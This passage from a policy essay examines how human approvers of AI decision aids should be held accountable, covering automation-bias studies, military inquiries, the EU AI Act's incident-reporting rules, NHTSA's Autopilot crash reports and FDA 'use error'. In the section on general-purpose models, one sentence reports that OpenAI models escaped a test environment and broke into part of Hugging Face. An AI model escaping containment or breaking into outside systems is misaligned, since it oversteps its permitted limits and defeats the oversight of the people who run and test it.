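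The main objection to protection is that people may check more carefully if they expect to answer for mistakes. Their checking could certainly improve. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 40 students had a computer aid and 40 did not. The aid failed to mention six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they had reliable gauges and knew that the aid could be wrong.

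The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Those with the aid also gave more correct responses, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. An organisation would therefore want people to catch more of the aid's mistakes without giving up its benefits.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance in an interview afterwards. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other goals, such as reaction time, did not have the same benefit. A benefits office that asked staff to explain only late decisions could therefore expect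 them to approve cases faster without checking them more carefully.

It is less clear that accountability works for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect from making airline pilots accountable in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also examined people's own sense of accountability, which an employer can't create just by adding a line to a contract. In a review of the field, Wilkins considers it unclear how well earlier research on accountability between people applies to automation.

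Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think more critically when they know before deciding that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they did. Punishment after an incident mostly reaches approvers in this second situation, though it may warn colleagues who have yet to decide. In an experiment with an AI-based dashboard, telling people about the system's possible errors made them check it more thoroughly, but reminding them of their own responsibility did not.

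Suppose, though, that the threat of punishment does make approvers more careful. In the earlier example of 100,000 recommendations a month, it might raise the share of wrong drafts they catch from 90 to 92 per cent. Incidents would then fall from 100 to 80 a month, a reduction of 240 a year. Suppose also that a new fault appears once a year and causes 45 extra incidents a month until someone corrects it, or 36 with the more careful approvers. The threat would still prevent more incidents than it caused unless the loss of reports delayed the correction by about seven months or more.

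A modest improvement in care could therefore justify some loss of reports, but not a delay like the one over Horizon, whose faults took about 20 years to come out. The two-point improvement is also invented, and no experiment described here measured the effect of punishment on approvers in their normal jobs. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's students had to explain themselves but did not risk their jobs. An office could similarly ask referees to explain a random sample of their approvals before anyone knew which were wrong.

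### Victims and separate proceedings

There are reasons besides deterrence to hold people responsible. A claimant who lost their home after a wrongful refusal can reasonably ask what happened, who will pay, and whether anyone broke the rules. The claimant would not get these answers from a confidential report, even if it improved the next version of the tool.

Separate proceedings can serve both purposes. The agency can tell the claimant what its records show and correct the decision without waiting for either inquiry. English hospitals, for example, have had a legal duty since 2014 to tell patients about serious harm and apologise. A court or disciplinary panel can then use the log, the file and its own witnesses to decide on compensation and misconduct. The claimant loses access to the approver's confidential statement, which might be important if the office kept poor records. Better records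 therefore make it easier to justify keeping statements confidential.

Memory is an uncertain source even when people have no need to lie. Some pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study later remembered warning signs that had not been there but would have supported their actions. A referee might similarly remember checking a document that was never in the file.

Separating the inquiry into what went wrong from the inquiry into who is to blame doesn't work when the same body controls both, as happened at the Post Office. Confidentiality alone would not have helped the postmasters, who also needed someone independent to examine Horizon. A small benefits office has a milder version of the problem if the manager who hears a referee's confidential account also writes their annual appraisal, because the manager can't forget the account even if the rules forbid its use.

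### Military inquiries and the Kuwait strike

After a serious aircraft accident, the American armed forces commonly hold two inquiries. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements given under that promise for discipline. Legal investigators take separate testimony, which commanders can use. The safety investigators give the legal investigators factual material such as wreckage analysis and flight data. The Supreme Court upheld part of this arrangement in 1984, ruling in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* that the Air Force did not have to release confidential safety statements under the Freedom of Information Act.

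The safety system generally does not cover losses caused by enemy action. A 2026 Army inquiry into an Iranian drone attack nevertheless tried to separate fact-finding from questions of misconduct, though there was no parallel inquiry into misconduct. The attack, on 1 March at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killed six American soldiers and wounded dozens of others. *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, an Associated Press report in the Times of Israel, cites an unnamed US official who described the findings about nine months after the attack, before the Army had published them.

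The investigators found that the drone had evaded the defences and that six trained medical staff were serving 165 soldiers at the port, twice as many as a rifle company of 140 would normally have, according to the official. The inquiry recommended no discipline. The official said its purpose was to determine facts and circumstances, and that a search for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. If the investigators had found misconduct, the Army would have reconsidered how it was investigating.

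Officers who had served at the port told the Associated Press that two generals had carried out the plan to station troops there despite knowing it lacked defences against drones. The inquiry was not looking for misconduct, so the lack of a recommendation for discipline is weak evidence that the generals were not at fault. When the findings emerged, it was unclear whether the Army would hold a second inquiry. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, had complained to Congress and wanted an outside investigation.

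The strike had no reported connection with a decision aid, but an agency that uses one could make the same mistake. It might hold an inquiry that judges no one, so that referees will speak openly, and then treat the result as clearing the managers who bought the tool. Families and claimants need to know at the start who will examine misconduct, and nobody whose own decisions are in question should choose the examiner.

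### The EU's rules on serious incidents

Confidential schemes depend on people's willingness to report. Several laws instead require companies to report serious harm, but the laws differ in how much the required reports reveal about a machine's part in a human decision.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident. The organisation using the system must tell the provider immediately, which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the organisation using the system. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not require anyone to report a near miss, such as a dangerous draft that an approver rejects.

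The harm can be indirect. The Commission's examples include a doctor misled by a faulty image analysis, a lender who refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score, and an employer who never considers good candidates because a recruitment tool discarded them. An approver's consent therefore does not break the causal link between the system and the harm. It also does not make the system low-risk, according to draft guidelines described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

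The exclusion for unexpected errors by users could undo much of this, unless regulators treat users' excessive trust in the AI as an expected error. They could cite the Act's mention of automation bias, but the draft leaves the question open.

A second limit is that the Commission wants providers to report a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. One wrongful refusal by a benefits tool would probably not qualify, but a pattern of refusals that discriminated against one group probably would. The duty to report can apply only after somebody notices the pattern. Providers must also monitor their systems' performance after sale, which may reveal the pattern if the organisations using the systems share their data.

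In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make the related criticism that the draft assumes one system and one event, although harm can build up over many events or arise from several systems interacting.

In the European Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025), the provider gives the software version, describes what went wrong with the system, the effects and the likely cause, and states who was operating the system. The question about the nature of the incident does not separately require the system's recommendation or what the approver thought before seeing it. A provider could therefore answer "user accepted incorrect output" without describing the output.

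The form for high-risk systems is less demanding than the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of those models must describe the outputs that led to an incident, the inputs, any failed safeguards and related patterns such as near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told European regulators when its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It warns that the rules may not cover future incidents.

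### Later dates and self-investigation

Providers of most decision aids have more time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

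The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so for now the duty seems to have little practical effect. Even after those dates, older systems will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits tool that an agency installs in 2026 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore operate for almost four years before the provider had to report a serious incident.

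The provider investigates its own system after reporting an incident. The European Commission says the provider must tell the authorities before making certain changes, such as overwriting training data or modifying log files. Authorities can obtain the documentation and training data, and in some circumstances the source code. Self-investigation is less of a problem if the authorities have the staff to use these powers.

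The Commission also wants the reports both to provide early warning and to make providers accountable, and these purposes conflict. A provider that reports candidly gives evidence to an authority that can order it to withdraw the product. Confidentiality rules protect the provider's trade secrets, but Article 73 does not give it the kind of immunity that the FAA gives to pilots.

### American crash reports and the Autopilot investigation

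The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a simpler trigger. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. These include crashes that involve a death or an injury needing hospital treatment. An amendment in June 2025 gave companies five days to report serious crashes.

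A company must report a crash even if it thinks the driver was entirely at fault. The 30-second rule also covers crashes in which the system handed control back just before impact. These requirements avoid the weakness of the EU's rule, under which the provider first judges whether its system probably caused the harm. An equivalent rule for benefits would require a report whenever an appeal body overturned an AI-drafted refusal, whether or not the referee had been careless.

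The crash reports contain little information about what the system did, however. Companies must state whether it was engaged and briefly describe the crash, but they can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information. Tesla has had these descriptions and the software versions removed from the public data. Outsiders can therefore count its crashes but can't easily tell whether they share a cause.

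NHTSA can demand more information by opening an investigation. In January 2017 it closed its inquiry into the 2016 crash in which a Tesla hit a lorry. It found no defect and noted that the driver should have had at least seven seconds to see the lorry. In August 2021 it opened another investigation after 11 Tesla crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Each of these crashes could have been blamed on an inattentive driver, but their similarity gave NHTSA a reason to examine Autopilot as well.

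NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault, and sorted the remaining 467 by what had happened.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as rain | 145 |
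| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering assistance | 111 |

Many of the drivers in the 211 crashes had evidently not been paying attention, so a report on each of those crashes could truthfully have recorded driver error. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system also did too little to keep drivers attentive and led them to expect more of it than it could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings and checks through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough, partly because cars with the update had continued to crash.

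This supports the argument that pooling can reveal a fault behind many human errors. It also suggests that blaming drivers does not always prevent correction. Public criticism of the drivers did not stop NHTSA, which had the legal power to obtain Tesla's data and enough similar crashes to compare.

### Medical devices and "use error"

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must report to the FDA, usually within 30 days, any death or serious injury to which a device may have contributed, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Federal law generally bars plaintiffs from using a hospital's report as evidence, which removes one reason not to report.

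The regulations list user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, so a company can't avoid reporting simply by saying that a nurse pressed the wrong button. The FDA prefers the term "use error" because it doesn't imply that the user was to blame. In its guidance on product design, the FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and isn't caused solely by a failure of the device. A confusing screen can therefore cause a use error.

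The European Commission notes that European medical-device law defines incidents to include use error due to "ergonomic features". For AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act leaves most incident reporting to that law and requires separate reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

The category "use error" does not record why the user made the error. It could include both a radiologist who accepts a false "no cancer" result and a technician who enters the wrong patient number. The FDA's form has space to describe the event but no required field for an algorithm's output or the clinician's first judgement.

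Some medical decision aids fall outside the reporting system. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to clinicians does not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its advice and it meets other conditions, such as not analysing medical images. This exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can check the advice will do so often enough to make regulation unnecessary. Even if they do not, and a patient is harmed as a result, the manufacturer has no duty under the device rules to report the harm. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, human involvement does not change a system's risk class.

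The main reporting rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Must the report include the machine's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider, after the organisation using the system alerts it | Serious harm that the system caused or probably caused | The draft form has no separate question about it |
| EU, the most powerful general-purpose models | Model developer | A serious incident involving the model | Yes, with the inputs |
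| US, driver assistance | Manufacturer or operator | A listed type of crash within 30 seconds of the system's use | No, only whether the system was engaged |
| US, medical devices | Manufacturer, importer or hospital | Death, serious injury or, for manufacturers and importers, a dangerous malfunction | No required field |

A wrongful refusal of unemployment benefits in Nevada would trigger none of the American rules in the table. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would run the database.

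Ezell and colleagues point out that existing voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an AI agent's written reasoning. Anonymity might persuade an approver to contribute, but it would protect a supplier less. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report but keep the aircraft type, which other pilots need to know. Analysts would likewise need the name and version of a decision aid, which would identify its supplier.
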